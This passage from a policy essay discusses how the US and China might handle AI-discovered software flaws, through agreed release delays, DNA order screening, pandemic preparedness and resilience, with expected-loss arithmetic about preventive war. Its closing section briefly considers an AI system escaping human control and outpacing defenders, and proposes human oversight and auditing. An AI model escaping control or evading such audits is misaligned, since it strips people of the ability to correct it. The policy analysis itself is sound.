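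Attacks have so far not surged the way discovered flaws have. Only 8% of the threat reports Rapid7 tracked described AI playing an operational part, and people still chose the targets. Defenders may have more time than the table suggests, but they can't count on it. Early access also doesn't protect against accidents during a model's development, such as the attack on Hugging Face.

### An agreed waiting period

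*Before parity*, an essay in China Books Review, proposes that the United States and China agree to a "defensive catch-up period" whenever a new model crosses a clearly defined threshold above the current state of the art. China would promise to observe the same delay if one of its models overtook the American ones.

The essay doesn't specify how long the delay should be, but the figures above give a rough idea. Suppose an important open-source project has 15 serious flaws and one person to fix them. Writing the fixes takes 210 days, and it takes another 107 days for half of the users to install the last one, for a total of 317 days. If open models catch up four months after public release, the release has to be delayed by 197 days. With two people sharing the work, the delay falls to 92 days. Paying more maintainers could thus shorten the delay by over three months, which might make the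 agreement easier for AI companies to accept.

The proposal's threshold could miss dangerous open-weight models. An open-weight model six months behind the best closed model would never be above the state of the art, so its developer could release it at once, even though that release might be the first to give criminals a dangerous ability without safeguards. The White House's voluntary cyber reviews reportedly don't cover open models either. A better rule would also set a fixed level of ability above which developers had to delay open releases if defenders weren't ready. Chinese companies make several of the leading open models, so such a rule would need Beijing's support.

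Each government could easily check whether a company had released a model early, but not whether the other government was using an unreleased model to break into its networks. During a long waiting period, Beijing might see only that American agencies could have a powerful hacking tool that China lacked. Extending the waiting period to cover offensive use by governments would make it more reassuring but much harder to verify.

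The essay suggests giving China a share of the protection in return for its restraint. Anthropic's engineers would use Mythos to test the software of selected Chinese companies, under a usage cap. Beijing would have to let Americans examine code its economy depends on, and Washington would worry about revealing how the model works. The same conflict between transparency and security has blocked many weapons inspections. Sharing the finished fixes would be simpler, since neither country would have to open its systems to the other.

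### Biological defence

In biology, defenders can't simply repair the weakness before an attack, so avoidance matters more. Companies that make custom DNA can compare each order with the genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens and check who the customer is. This works only if nearly all suppliers do it, because a determined buyer will look for one that doesn't.

How urgent this is depends partly on how much AI helps untrained people. In a 2025 randomised trial by Hong and colleagues, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks modelled on producing a virus. Some could use the AI models of the time, while the others relied on the internet. About 5% of the AI group completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with about 7% of the internet group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of those differences was statistically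 significant.

The result is mildly reassuring about the models of mid-2025, but we can infer little from it about newer models or about people who already have laboratory training. So few participants finished the sequence that the trial would probably not have detected even a doubling of the success rate. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) found that models outperformed experts with PhDs at answering open-ended questions and solving laboratory problems. Good written advice evidently doesn't turn a novice into a competent technician, but it may become more useful as models improve.

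If avoidance fails, early detection limits the damage. Laboratories can look for unfamiliar genetic material in sewage or patient samples. If an outbreak doubles every five days, detecting it 15 days sooner means an eighth as many people have caught the disease when the response begins.

Vaccines take longer. In the COVID-19 pandemic, about 11 months passed between the publication of the virus's genome and the first vaccine authorisations in Western countries, which was extraordinarily fast. Seven months of early access to an AI model would not be enough to repeat this, even if scientists knew which pathogen to expect. Respirators and other protective equipment work against many airborne diseases that nobody has identified yet, so governments can buy them in advance and give them first to the people who keep hospitals, power and food supplies running.

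Preparation can't replace controls on the most dangerous models, because an attack might be much cheaper than the defence against it. *Converging Risks* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) recommends restricting abilities that favour attackers while strengthening defences, and warns that governments should not use resilience as an excuse for risks they could have prevented.

### Why resilience makes a preventive attack less tempting

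A country can make itself more resilient without trusting its rival. Backup power protects Chinese hospitals whatever the United States does, and neither government has to inspect the other's hospitals to know that its own have become safer.

Resilience can also discourage preventive war. In the earlier example of American promises, a rival attacked because it expected to lose 120 by waiting and only 100 by going to war. If better defences at home convinced the rival that the chance of AI giving anyone dominance was 0.4 rather than 0.5, its expected loss from waiting would fall to 96, and it would hold back. Hardened AI infrastructure instead makes an attack less likely to succeed.

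Resilience also gives leaders time. If banks and telephone networks keep working through a cyberattack, a government can find out whether it came from a rival, a criminal or a runaway AI agent before deciding how to respond.

Even good defences can worry a rival, as missile defences did before the ABM Treaty. Software repairs are less threatening because they often protect both countries. *Before parity* notes that China will benefit as companies repair software used worldwide, though its growing use of homegrown programs may leave it with flaws that nobody else is looking for. A long list of unrepaired flaws is more alarming because its holder could use them for attacks, so fixing them quickly would also reassure a rival.

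None of this would do much against an AI system that had escaped human control and could find new flaws faster than people could fix old ones. To prevent a gradual loss of control, Bernardi and colleagues suggest keeping people in charge of important decisions and auditing AI systems' decisions. These measures work only while people can understand and overrule those decisions.

Working hospitals and a stock of respirators also would not stop a country that had learned how to disable its rival's nuclear forces. A government that feared this might put the chance that AI could bring dominance at 0.9 despite all its preparations. With the other figures unchanged, it would expect to lose 216 by waiting, more than twice what it would lose in a war.
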